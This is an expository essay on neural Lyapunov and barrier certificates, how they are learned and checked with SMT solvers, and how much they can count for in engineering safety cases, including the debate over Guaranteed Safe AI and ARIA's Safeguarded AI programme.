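# Whether learned safety certificates can serve as evidence in safety cases

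## What a safety certificate states and what a safety case asks for

In control engineering, a safety certificate is a mathematical function, not a document signed by an authority. It is used to prove how a controlled machine will behave, for instance that a drone will settle at its hover point or that a vehicle will never cross the edge of its lane. The function assigns a number to every state the machine can be in, and if those numbers satisfy a few inequalities, a theorem gives a guarantee about the machine's whole future. The theory is more than a century old, and for most of that time engineers found certificates by hand. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to serve as certificates, often alongside a neural network controller. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys the early work.

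Unlike a safety certificate, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Whether a learned certificate can be part of that evidence depends on exactly what it proves.

### State, controller and closed loop

The state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the inputs still to come, fixes its future. For a pendulum these are the angle and the angular velocity. The dynamics give the rate of change of the state x under an input u, such as a motor torque:

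dx/dt = f(x, u) in continuous time, or xₖ₊₁ = F(xₖ, uₖ) in discrete time,

where the second form suits a digital controller that acts once per clock tick. A controller is a rule π that picks the input from the state, u = π(x). Substituting it into the dynamics gives the closed loop, dx/dt = f(x, π(x)) or xₖ₊₁ = F(xₖ, π(xₖ)). Nothing is left to choose in a closed loop. Provided f and π are reasonably smooth, each starting state has exactly one trajectory. If π is a neural network, the network is now part of the dynamics.

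A simulation follows a system from one starting state at a time, and there are infinitely many starting states. A certificate can cover all of them without simulating any. Tedrake (2024), in his MIT course notes *Underactuated Robotics*, introduces the idea with a damped pendulum, whose equation of motion has no convenient solution formula. The pendulum's total energy E, kinetic plus potential, is easy to write down, and its rate of change is −b(dθ/dt)², where θ is the angle and b is the damping coefficient. This rate is never positive, so the pendulum never gains energy on any trajectory.

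### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function V generalises energy to systems that have no natural energy. Put the target state at the origin, and let D, the domain, be a region around it. The conditions are

V(0) = 0,

V(x) > 0 for every other x in D,

dV/dt = ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0 for every other x in D.

In discrete time the third line becomes V(F(x, π(x))) − V(x) < 0. Each line concerns a single state. For example, dV/dt at x can be evaluated from the slope of V and the direction in which the closed loop moves at x, without knowing the rest of the trajectory.

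To get from states to trajectories, let c > 0 and suppose that the sublevel set, all states where V(x) ≤ c, is closed and bounded and lies inside D. A trajectory that starts in this set cannot leave it, because it would have to pass through a state where V = c and V is about to rise, and dV/dt is negative at every state where V = c. V therefore keeps falling along the trajectory. Suppose V levelled off at some value m > 0. The trajectory would then stay among states where V lies between m and c. On that set, which excludes the origin, dV/dt has a largest value, some negative number −r. V would fall by at least r per unit of time and eventually drop below zero, which the second condition forbids. Hence V tends to zero, and the state tends to the origin.

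The discrete-time argument starts more simply. Each step from a state where V is at most c makes V smaller, so the next state is also in the sublevel set, and by induction so is every later state. The requirement that the whole sublevel set lie inside D matters more than in continuous time, because a discrete system jumps and could otherwise land in a separate piece of the set outside D, where nobody checked the conditions.

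If the third condition holds only with ≤, the proof of confinement needs a slightly different argument and the proof of convergence fails. This happens with the pendulum, whose energy stops changing for an instant at the top of each swing. Tedrake handles this case with LaSalle's theorem, under which the state converges to the largest set it can remain in while dV/dt stays at zero.

The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system converges. The proof above shows that every qualifying sublevel set lies inside this region, but not that the whole domain D does. A trajectory can leave the domain even while V decreases along it, if the domain's edge cuts across the level sets. Dawson and colleagues state the theorem with the whole domain as the region of attraction, which is too generous unless no trajectory can leave the domain. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear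 systems from data* (2026) handles this correctly for a magnetically levitated iron ball, estimating the region only by sublevel sets that fit inside the set where V decreases. The set where V decreases is larger than any of these sublevel sets, which the paper takes as a sign that the true region is larger than the guaranteed one. It may be, but a decrease in V at a state does not prove convergence from that state.

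### One example in full

Take a system with a single number as its state and no input left to choose:

dx/dt = −x + x³.

It rests at −1, 0 and 1. Try V = x². It is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, so only the third condition needs work:

dV/dt = 2x · (−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²).

For 0 < |x| < 1, x² and 1 − x² are both positive, so dV/dt is negative. It is zero at |x| = 1 and positive beyond that, so V does not show convergence from those states. For any c between 0 and 1, the sublevel set is the interval from −√c to √c, and every trajectory that starts in it converges to zero. Letting c approach 1 covers every starting state strictly between −1 and 1. The estimate is exact here because a system that starts at 1 stays at 1.

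This equation has an explicit solution, so we can check the claim. Starting from x = 0.9, the state is at about 0.60 after one unit of time and 0.27 after two. The certificate gives the point that the state approaches from every start in the interval, but not where the state is at any given time.

The inequality holds by a much smaller margin near the target and near the edge of the interval than midway between them. The derivative is −0.375 at x = 0.5, but about −0.039 at x = 0.99 and about −0.0002 at x = 0.01. These small margins don't affect a proof by hand, but rounding errors might affect a check by computer.

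### Barrier certificates and control barrier functions

Convergence is often not what matters. A car need not settle anywhere, provided it never hits anything. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, define safety accordingly: no trajectory that starts in a given initial set X₀ ever enters a given unsafe set Xᵤ. A barrier certificate B proves this by drawing a line between the two sets that trajectories cannot cross. The conditions are

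B(x) ≥ 0 for every x in X₀,

B(x) < 0 for every x in Xᵤ,

dB/dt > 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

Half the literature, including Dawson and colleagues, uses the opposite sign convention, with B negative on the safe side. For the proof, suppose a trajectory starts where B ≥ 0 and reaches the unsafe set, where B < 0. B changes continuously along the trajectory, so there is a last moment before that at which B = 0. B is rising at that moment, so it becomes positive and must pass through zero again later, which is a contradiction. If the conditions hold only on a domain D, the conclusion applies only while the trajectory remains in D. In discrete time, a trajectory can cross from B > 0 to B < 0 without landing on B = 0, so the third condition must cover the whole safe side. Whenever B(x) ≥ 0, the next state must also satisfy B ≥ 0.

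A worked case comes from Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, where a language model proposes certificates and separate tools verify them. The closed loop has two state variables and a cosine in its dynamics. It starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 centred at (2, 2). The proposed barrier is B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², whose zero line is the unit circle. The first two conditions are plain geometry. For the third, the derivative under the proposed controller comes to

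dB/dt = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (x₁²/5 − 7/5)x₁x₂ + (2/5)(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

On the unit circle, the first two terms sum to at least 1, the third is at least −7/10, and the last is nonnegative. So dB/dt is at least 3/10 everywhere on the circle, and no trajectory from the initial set reaches the disc.

The third condition needs its strict sign because the weaker condition, dB/dt ≥ 0 on the line, does not guarantee safety. For example, in the system dx/dt = 1 with B = −x³, the safe side is x ≤ 0. The slope of B vanishes at x = 0, so dB/dt = 0 there and the weaker condition holds, but the state still moves into the unsafe side. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the weaker version to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s, which also requires that the slope of the function not vanish on the boundary.

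Both kinds of certificate so far take the controller as given. A control barrier function h leaves it open. Its condition is that at every state x in a domain reaching somewhat beyond the safe set, some allowed input u satisfies

∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −γh(x),

for a fixed γ > 0. (Ames and colleagues allow any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero in place of γh.) If the controller always picks such an input, then the quantity e^(γt)h never decreases along a trajectory, because its derivative is e^(γt)(dh/dt + γh) ≥ 0. Therefore h(x(t)) ≥ h(x(0))e^(−γt), and a system that starts with h ≥ 0 keeps it. Konda, Ames and Coogan (2019), in *Characterizing Safety*, show that comparison arguments of this sort, made over the whole domain, remove the need for the requirement on the slope. The discrete-time condition in *Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions*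 (2023) is h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η)h(xₖ) with η between 0 and 1, and there the proof is a multiplication: after k steps h is at least (1 − η)ᵏ times its starting value.

For a cart that moves at commanded speed u towards a wall at x = 1, take h = 1 − x. The condition becomes u ≤ γ(1 − x), a speed limit that tightens as the cart nears the wall but lets it get arbitrarily close. An older approach required h never to decrease, which Ames and colleagues point out is needlessly strict because it also locks the system inside every smaller level set. Whether h is a control barrier function also depends on the set of allowed inputs. If the cart has momentum and limited brakes, 1 − x no longer qualifies, since a fast cart close to the wall will hit it however hard it brakes. A usable function has to subtract the stopping distance from 1 − x.

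A control barrier function proves that a safe input exists at every state, but not that the onboard controller applies one. Cao and colleagues therefore verify each certificate against one specific controller. An engineer who relies on the existence proof has to ensure separately that the system applies a safe input, commonly by solving a small optimisation problem at every instant to find the safe input nearest to the one proposed by the main controller.

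### Why people train networks for this

The theorems say what a certificate must satisfy and nothing about how to find one. For linear systems there is a recipe: a stable linear system always has a quadratic Lyapunov function, and standard software computes it. For polynomial systems there is a partial one, sum-of-squares optimisation. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares cannot be negative, and the search for such a decomposition is a convex problem that computers solve reliably at modest sizes. In the example above, for states with x² ≤ c,

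−dV/dt = 2(1 − c)x² + 2x²(c − x²).

The first term is a square times a number that is positive when c < 1, and the second is a square times a factor that is nonnegative on the sublevel set. The identity is the proof, and anyone can check it by multiplying it out.

The method has two restrictions. First, the dynamics must be polynomial or be converted to polynomial form. *Minimal Information Control Invariance via Vector Quantization* (2026) replaces trigonometric dynamics with a third-order Taylor polynomial, so the resulting proof applies to the polynomial. Tedrake notes that one can also keep sines and cosines, with more elaborate bookkeeping. Second, the user must fix the degree of the polynomial V in advance, and there may be no suitable polynomial of any degree. The system dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y converges to the origin from everywhere, as V = log(1 + x²) + y² proves, yet *On Algebraic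 Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) shows that no polynomial or ratio of polynomials is a Lyapunov function for it over the whole plane. Its trajectories can grow exponentially before they shrink. Starting from x = 1, y = 10, the value of x rises above 800 before converging to zero.

A stable system may have no polynomial Lyapunov function even near its target. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (Liu and Fitzsimmons, 2026) proves this with a cubic system in the plane, and the Lean proof checker has verified the proof. In polar coordinates the system is dr/dt = r³(−1 + 5cos 2θ), dθ/dt = r². The state circles the origin, moving outwards in some directions and inwards in others, with a net drift inwards. The system has an explicit Lyapunov function, (x² + y²)exp(−10xy/(x² + y²)), but no polynomial one, even in an arbitrarily small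 neighbourhood of the origin.

A neural network has no such template and, given enough units, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. High-degree polynomials can do that too, but Dawson and colleagues argue that networks grow more slowly as variables are added. A general polynomial of degree 6 has 84 coefficients in three variables and 8,008 in ten, whereas the first layer of a network grows only in proportion to the number of variables. Networks also don't require the dynamics to take a particular form. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) cites this generality as its reason for moving away from sum-of-squares methods, and reports much larger certified regions in its numerical experiments.

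Liu and Fitzsimmons prove their negative result for every real-analytic function, meaning every function that equals its own Taylor series near each point. A network built from the popular tanh units is real-analytic, so for their system no tanh network of any size meets the strict conditions all the way down to the origin. The approximation theorem guarantees that a tanh network can come as close as one likes to a function that meets them, but closeness is not enough at the origin, where the margin shrinks to nothing. Fitzsimmons and Liu have elsewhere proposed a network architecture suited to such systems, so the obstacle applies to one common design and not to learning in general. Tedrake reports that polynomial templates work surprisingly often in practice, since a system with one Lyapunov function usually has many near it.

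Training turns the conditions into a penalty. Write each condition as cᵢ(x, V) ≤ 0, draw N sample states x₁ to x_N, and adjust the network to reduce

loss = Σᵢ (αᵢ/N) Σⱼ max(cᵢ(xⱼ, V), 0),

where the weights αᵢ set how much each condition counts. A sample that meets every condition adds nothing. For an inverted pendulum, Dawson and colleagues train a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on 10,000 such samples. A loss of zero then means that the conditions hold at 10,000 states, and the theorem needs them at all states. Between two samples the network may do anything its weights permit. If one also knows how fast dV/dt can change from place to place, dense samples can be worked up into a proof, but 10,000 points that give a grid of 100 by 100 in two dimensions give fewer than five per axis in six.

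SciML's *Estimating the Region of Attraction*, a tutorial for an open-source scientific computing project, trains a small network on the equation from the example above, dx/dt = −x + x³. V is positive away from the origin by construction, and training penalises a rising V at grid points 0.1 apart. The estimated region of attraction runs from −0.788 to 0.821, which lies inside the true interval from −1 to 1. This comparison is possible only because the true interval is already known. The estimate itself is a list of grid points at which V is at most 1, and no step of the procedure proves that V falls at every state between them.

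A trained network is therefore only a candidate until something establishes that the inequalities hold over the whole domain. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) divides the work between a learner, which proposes a candidate from samples, and a verifier, which checks it over the whole domain and returns any counterexample for another round. The learner need not be reliable, because trust in the certificate depends entirely on the verifier's check.

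### What a safety case is made of

A successful check proves a theorem about a closed loop, but someone still has to decide whether to switch on a machine. That decision is usually based on an assurance case. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes its three parts: a claim, which states the property at issue; evidence about the system's design, construction and tested behaviour; and an argument for why this evidence is enough to support the claim. When the claim is about safety, the assurance case is called a safety case. Large cases break the top claim into subclaims, each with its own argument and evidence.

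A safety case also includes context and assumptions. The context specifies the system, use and environment that the claim covers. The assumptions are statements that the argument relies on without establishing them. In Rushby's example, engineers show that an aircraft component is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two. The argument then needs the assumption that no other mode exists. If there is another mode, the three subclaims don't establish that the component is safe, even if all three are true.

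For the cart and the wall, a very small safety case might read:

- Claim: the cart does not hit the end wall.
- Argument: the controller keeps the cart in a set of states that excludes the wall, and the real cart moves as the model does.
- Evidence: a verified barrier certificate for the model and this controller; records of braking tests.
- Context and assumptions: a dry indoor track and loads up to 20 kg; the position sensor is accurate to one centimetre.

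Rushby distinguishes deductive steps, where the conclusion must be true if the premises are, from inductive steps, where the premises strongly support the conclusion but leave some doubt. The step from the barrier inequalities to "no trajectory of the model reaches the wall" is deductive, and the proof is given above. Concluding from a dozen braking tests that "the real cart moves as the model does" is inductive, and would remain so even if more tests strengthened it. Because a safety case for a physical machine always contains inductive steps, Rushby holds that it can never be unequivocal proof. A verified certificate is as close to unequivocal as engineering evidence gets, but we still need to determine which claim in a safety case it can support.

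## Three views of what a verified certificate is worth

Researchers who agree on the mathematics of certificates disagree about how much a verified one should count in deciding whether to switch on a machine. Some treat it as a proof, and therefore as stronger than any amount of testing. Others point out that the proof is about a model, and expect to learn little from it about the machine itself. People who write and review safety cases tend to think a certificate's worth depends on the argument it is used in, because the same certificate can support most of one argument and very little of another.

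### The certificate as a proof

Safety is a claim about every case, and tests cover only some of them. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) writes the claim that a program P is safe as

Safe(P): for all x and s, not Viol(P, x, s),

where Viol(P, x, s) means that P breaks the safety rule in the case that x and s describe. One violation refutes this statement, but no finite number of clean test runs establishes it. The paper concludes that only a proof can assure safety in this strict sense. The undecidability theorems of logic don't rule that out. They show that no single procedure sorts all programs into safe and unsafe ones, which leaves engineers free to prove that a particular program is safe, although some safe programs have no proof in a given theory.

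Testing can be weak evidence of a low failure rate. Suppose a machine fails on a fraction p of its runs, and testers draw runs at random from the conditions it will meet in use. The chance of n clean runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/1,000 this drops below 5% after about 3,000 runs, so 3,000 clean runs support a failure rate under one in a thousand with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate under one in a million takes about three million clean runs, and the result no longer holds if the conditions change. A barrier proof covers every state in the initial set, including those no tester would draw, without assuming how often they occur.

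Abate builds a research programme on this advantage under the name "neural proofs". A neural proof combines a proof rule with a certificate. The rule is a theorem that the system meets its specification if a function with certain properties exists, and the certificate is such a function. The Lyapunov conditions are one rule among many. To prove that a program terminates, computer scientists use a ranking function, which is positive and decreases at every step until the program stops. For systems with random disturbances, the certificate can be a supermartingale, a function whose expected value never rises. Abate concedes that pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier is unintuitive, but reports that it works on a surprising variety of problems.

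If the verifier is sound, nobody has to trust the learner. At worst, poor training data or too short a training run produces a candidate that the verifier rejects. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme, Ammann recommends neural certificates because an AI system does the hard work of searching while "the checker stays small and trusted". This matters more as AI systems write more of the controllers, since human reviewers can't keep up.

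Ammann also cites the best practical evidence that proofs are useful outside mathematics. In HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. This supports proofs about software more than proofs about flight. A kernel runs on a processor with a published instruction set, so its model can be very close to the real thing, while no existing model describes the air around a helicopter as exactly.

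Some supporters do not insist on a proof. Abate describes a method by Rickard and colleagues that drops the SMT solver, which searches for counterexamples, and derives a statistical guarantee from the training samples. The method scales better and does not need to be given a model. But its result is only "probably approximately correct", meaning that, with high confidence, violations are rare. This guarantee is closer to the evidence from the 3,000 clean runs than to a Lyapunov proof.

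### From certificates to Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024 seventeen researchers, including David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Abate, proposed extending this reasoning to advanced AI, under the name Guaranteed Safe AI. Their approach has three components, each with a counterpart in the barrier certificates of control engineering. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, as the dynamics f do for a drone. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, as the unsafe set does. A verifier produces a proof that others can inspect, showing that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a number, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm.

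In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. To show that such guarantees are feasible, he describes a small experiment with a neural network that had learned to add. An automated tool extracted the network's algorithm as Python code, and the researchers then proved in the verification language Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. However, addition has an exact specification, and critics doubt that anyone can write one for the harms that matter most.

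The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the largest attempt to put the idea into practice, the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. By 2026 the programme had moved away from this plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote that it had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine-learning systems because general-purpose models were acquiring the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for writing and checking proofs.

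The agency then cancelled a planned second round of applications to cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the round was meant to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than general-purpose chat access, but rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027. It now starts with cybersecurity and will move to physical systems as its tools mature. ARIA's *Funded projects* still lists Abate's work on certifying AI agents and Mirco Giacobbe's work on supermartingale certificates as active.

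ARIA's reasons for the change did not include a finding that certificates fail. But the programme gave up a round of demonstrations that could have shown how well proofs about a world model hold for physical systems.

### The certificate as a statement about a model

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) contains an example that illustrates the main objection to treating certificates as proofs of safety. A car controlled by a neural network follows another car that drives at constant speed. Let v be the closing speed and B the braking deceleration. If the gap is larger than v²/(2B) and the network always brakes at a rate of at least B, the cars never collide.

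At v = 20 m/s, the required gap is 25 metres on a dry road, where B = 8 m/s², and 50 metres on a wet road, where the tyres can provide only 4 m/s². The proof for the dry road covers a car that starts braking 30 metres behind another, but on the wet road that car would hit the one in front at a closing speed of about 13 m/s. The proof is valid, but its assumption that B = 8 m/s² is false on the wet road.

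*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that formal verification covers all cases within a model, but its guarantees are only as good as that model. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* argues for proof, but lists four conditions that must hold before an accepted proof guarantees anything about the deployed system. Two of these are that the verifier is sound and that the mathematical definitions capture what people mean by safety. A proof checker cannot determine whether the definitions do so.

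Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, go further and say that existing work "cannot actually achieve provable guarantees". Engineers use machine learning for functions they cannot program by hand, often because the environment is open and changing, as in city traffic. These functions usually have no complete specification to verify against. The networks are too large for formal methods, and verification is harder still when a network controls a plant with strongly nonlinear dynamics. Developers also keep retraining their systems.

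Bensalem and colleagues propose statistical guarantees instead. They measure a network N by its generalisation error,

G = Σₓ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] · O(x),

where f(x) is the correct output for input x (here f does not stand for the dynamics), the bracketed term is 1 when the network is wrong and 0 when it is right, and O(x) is the probability that x occurs in use. G is therefore the chance that the network gets the next input wrong. Their method would establish bounds on such quantities for each component and work out what they imply for the whole system. Where testing before deployment isn't enough, engineers would also use operating records to estimate, for example, the chance of a failure within the next hour.

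A statistical guarantee doesn't need exact dynamics, but it also depends on a model, because someone has to supply O by forecasting how people will use the machine. If a camera network errs on 10% of night images and 0.01% of day images, and 1% of images are taken at night, G is about 0.0011. If the operator adds night shifts and the share of night images rises to 30%, G rises 27-fold to about 0.03, although the network hasn't changed.

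Bensalem and colleagues' arguments are strongest for perception. Nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, whereas the specification for a Lyapunov function is a few inequalities over known variables, and the networks are often much smaller than perception networks. Their point about retraining applies fully to certificates, because retraining a controller changes the closed loop, and the old certificate is not proven valid for the new loop until someone runs the verifier again.

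Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) looks at what existing proofs cover. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to guarantee that the Perseverance rover's landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. The guarantee did not cover a defective transistor, let alone the landing as a whole. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the total failure risk of Mars missions, roughly half of which have failed. By those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate from about 50% to 40%, which is a worthwhile improvement but far from a guarantee of success.

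Speaking in a personal capacity, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the software-testing library Hypothesis, applies the same criticism to Guaranteed Safe AI in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model does not solve the problem because the proposal has "just moved it around a bit", and its supporters still have to show that the model matches the world and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put the effort into asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't matter.

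However, moving a problem can be progress. The proof about the two cars replaces the question of whether a neural network drives safely with the questions of whether the brakes deliver 8 m/s² and whether the car in front holds its speed. A test crew can measure the braking, and anyone can see that constant speed is an unrealistic assumption.

### How far the appeal to engineering practice goes

Defenders of certificates can reply that every engineering analysis rests on a model, and that structural engineers' calculations are useful even though they assume idealised steel and loads. Dickson accepts the comparison but argues that such calculations give estimates, usually based on past results, whereas supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI promise guarantees, in effect a failure rate of zero. This is somewhat unfair to the proposal, which allows for probabilities and states its guarantees relative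 to a world model. Because the guarantees depend on that model, the main question is whether anyone can write a good enough one.

Engineers can write down a model of a drone. The state consists of position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates, the laws of mechanics supply most of the dynamics, and engineers can measure the mass and thrust. Where they are unsure of a parameter or expect gusts of wind, they can include a range of values in the model and prove the safety property for the whole range. The appeal to ordinary engineering practice therefore works well for drones.

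Barrier certificates are poorly suited to a chatbot that must not spread misinformation. As Dickson observes, its developers cannot know whether a reply will end up in a private email or a political speech, so it is unclear which parts of the world, or whose minds, they would have to model. People also disagree about which outputs belong in the unsafe set, since even a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context. Without a model of the dynamics or an agreed unsafe set, developers cannot write down the conditions for a barrier certificate. The argument that all models are approximate does not help here, because it assumes that a model exists.

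Biology is an intermediate case, because the laws are partly known but the systems are enormous. Dickson notes that one of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell of two billion atoms, and a human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs initial data, and mapping one millionth of a human brain took Google researchers years and filled 1.4 petabytes. Faster AI progress than ARIA expected may make proofs much easier to find, but searching for proofs cannot supply missing measurements.

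A reader's comment published with Dickson's essay objects that the proposals are more modest. Building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens does not require simulating a human body. The forbidden sequences can be a finite list, and the relevant state is largely the contents of a computer's memory, which engineers can model almost exactly. Much of the criticism does not apply to this version of the proposal, but its theorem is also weaker. It would establish only that the machine never produces a sequence on the list, and experts would still have to judge whether the list is complete.

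### The certificate as one item of evidence

Among assurance-case researchers, the usual approach is to ask which claim a certificate supports. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, divides the overall goal, that a system does what its customer wants, into four claims:

1. The written requirements capture what the customer has in mind.
2. What the engineers assume about the world is true.
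3. A system that follows the specification would meet the requirements, provided the assumptions hold.
4. The finished system does follow the specification, again provided the assumptions hold.

For the cart that must not hit the end wall of its track, a barrier certificate supports the third claim, that a controller with this formula keeps the modelled cart away from the wall. If the verifier examined the code that runs on the cart, the certificate also helps support the fourth. It does not support the second claim, which would be false if the model assumed a dry floor and the real one were damp. It does not support the first claim either, because the warehouse owner presumably also wants the cart not to hit people on the track, and the barrier function does not represent people.

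Rushby counts a system as fault-free only if all four claims are true, so confidence that it is fault-free can't exceed confidence in the least certain claim. If engineers are 90% sure of their assumptions about braking, even a flawless certificate leaves them at most 90% sure of the system, and twenty more braking tests may help more than a better proof. In another project, the physics may be well established, and most of the doubt may be about a neural network controller that nobody can understand by reading its weights. A certificate could then supply most of the missing confidence. The best argument against giving certificates a fixed weight is that their value depends on where the doubt lies.

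When a safety case uses a formal proof, Rushby requires it also to justify trust in the automated analysis and to show that the formal documents mean what their readers take them to mean. Komendantskaya shows how engineers can make part of this reasoning checkable by splitting a proof into three lemmas. The first establishes a property of the network. The second extends that property to the network combined with the code that converts its inputs and outputs. The third derives safety for the whole program. In the two-car example, the network works with numbers between −1 and 1, while the safety condition concerns metres and metres per second, so an error in the conversion could make a correct theorem about the network irrelevant to the car.

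*Affirmative safety* (2024) suggests that regulators could require formal arguments for the safety of the most advanced AI models, in addition to empirical evidence. Developers would first have to find a statement that, if true, would be evidence of safety, and then prove it. The paper found few formal safety guarantees for such models at the time.

Engineers who work on runtime assurance also judge a certificate by its role in a larger design. In their designs, a monitor supervises a complex controller and can hand control to a simpler backup. Ammann proposes certifying all three together, so the safety argument may not need a proof about the complex controller on its own.

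The weakness of this approach is that it gives no verdict until someone has written the argument, and a developer who wants to deploy may write a generous one. Existing standards offer limited protection, since Bensalem and colleagues find that they state high-level principles and leave the concrete methods to interpretation. As a safeguard, Rushby requires the argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that its writers have considered everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information would change their assessment. That is a very high standard for a learning system in an open environment, and Rushby only speculates about how to provide credible assurance when neither the system nor its surroundings are predictable.

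### Five questions of fact

The positions are closer than the titles of some papers and talks suggest. Abate claims a proof only about the model, Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to remain part of a wider portfolio, and Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. Much of the remaining disagreement is about five questions of fact. Did the verifier check the exact inequalities that the theorem requires, or a version with tolerances and excluded regions? How many state variables and how large a network can it handle and still finish the check? What happens when the system reaches states that nobody checked or sampled? Is the verifier free of errors, and does the deployed code, with its rounded floating-point arithmetic, compute the same functions that the verifier examined? How closely does the model match the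 plant, at deployment and after years of wear?

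## How certificates are learned and checked with SMT and mixed-integer solvers

Anyone who wants to know whether a verifier checked the exact inequalities has to look at what it received and what its answer means. The task is to find network weights θ for which

φ(θ, x) holds for every state x in the domain D,

where φ stands for all the certificate's conditions together. Searching over θ and over all x at once is hard for any solver, so the learner picks θ from samples and the verifier then checks every x with θ fixed. Computer scientists call this learner–verifier loop counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS, and used it to generate programs before control engineers took it up.

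### One pass through the loop

Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2025), in *A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models*, describe the loop as it runs in their tool Fossil. To get a barrier certificate, the user supplies the dynamics, the starting set X₀, the unsafe set Xᵤ, the domain and the shape of the network. Fossil draws a separate batch of samples from each set. The third barrier condition applies only where B = 0, and random samples almost never land exactly there, so the tool uses the samples in a thin band where |B(x)| ≤ ε. In the sign convention used so far, the loss has one term per condition:

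L = (1/N₀) Σ m(−B(x)) over the samples from X₀

 + (1/Nᵤ) Σ m(B(x)) over the samples from Xᵤ

 + (1/N) Σ m(−dB/dt) over the samples in the band.

Here m is an increasing function, so each term grows as its condition gets closer to failing. If the controller is also a network, its weights affect only the third term, because only dB/dt depends on the dynamics. Edwards and colleagues found this signal too weak for tasks in which the system has to reach a target. They added a term that rewards motion towards the origin, and the success rate on six such benchmarks rose from 80% to 97%.

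A small example shows what the verifier adds. Take a damped oscillator, dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x − y, and let the learner choose c in V = x² + cxy + y². Differentiating gives

dV/dt = −cx² − cxy + (c − 2)y².

Suppose the learner starts with c = 0. Then dV/dt = −2y², which is negative unless y = 0, so a million random samples would probably show no violation. The verifier searches for any state other than the origin with V ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ 0, and it can return (1, 0), where dV/dt is zero.

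The learner adds that state to its training set and trains again. A penalty of the form max(dV/dt, 0) would leave c unchanged, since it is zero at the new state. Fossil can instead use the softplus function, m(z) = log(1 + eᶻ), which is still positive and rising at z = 0, so training increases c. Any c between 0 and 1.6 gives a valid Lyapunov function. With c = 1, for example, −dV/dt and V both equal x² + xy + y² = (x + y/2)² + 3y²/4, which is positive everywhere except at the origin. The verifier now finds no violating state, and the loop stops.

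With more weights and variables, adding a single counterexample to the training data changes little. Fossil therefore adds random points around each counterexample and also follows the gradient from it towards larger violations. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) likewise adds samples from a small neighbourhood of each counterexample.

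Fossil also rounds the trained weights before it builds the verifier's formula, because coefficients around 10⁻⁸ slow solvers down. Rounding changes the function, so the proof applies only to the rounded version. An engineer who deployed the unrounded network would be using an unverified function.

### The query that an SMT solver receives

An SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) decides whether values exist that make a logical formula true. To prove that the conditions hold everywhere, the program negates them and has the solver look for a solution. For a barrier certificate the negated formula is

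(x ∈ X₀ and B(x) < 0) or (x ∈ Xᵤ and B(x) ≥ 0) or (B(x) = 0 and dB/dt ≤ 0).

If the solver returns "sat", it also returns a state x that satisfies the formula, which is a counterexample. If it returns "unsat", no state in the domain satisfies the formula, so every state in the domain meets all three conditions, as the theorem requires. This inference depends on the solver being sound, meaning that it never returns "unsat" when a solution exists.

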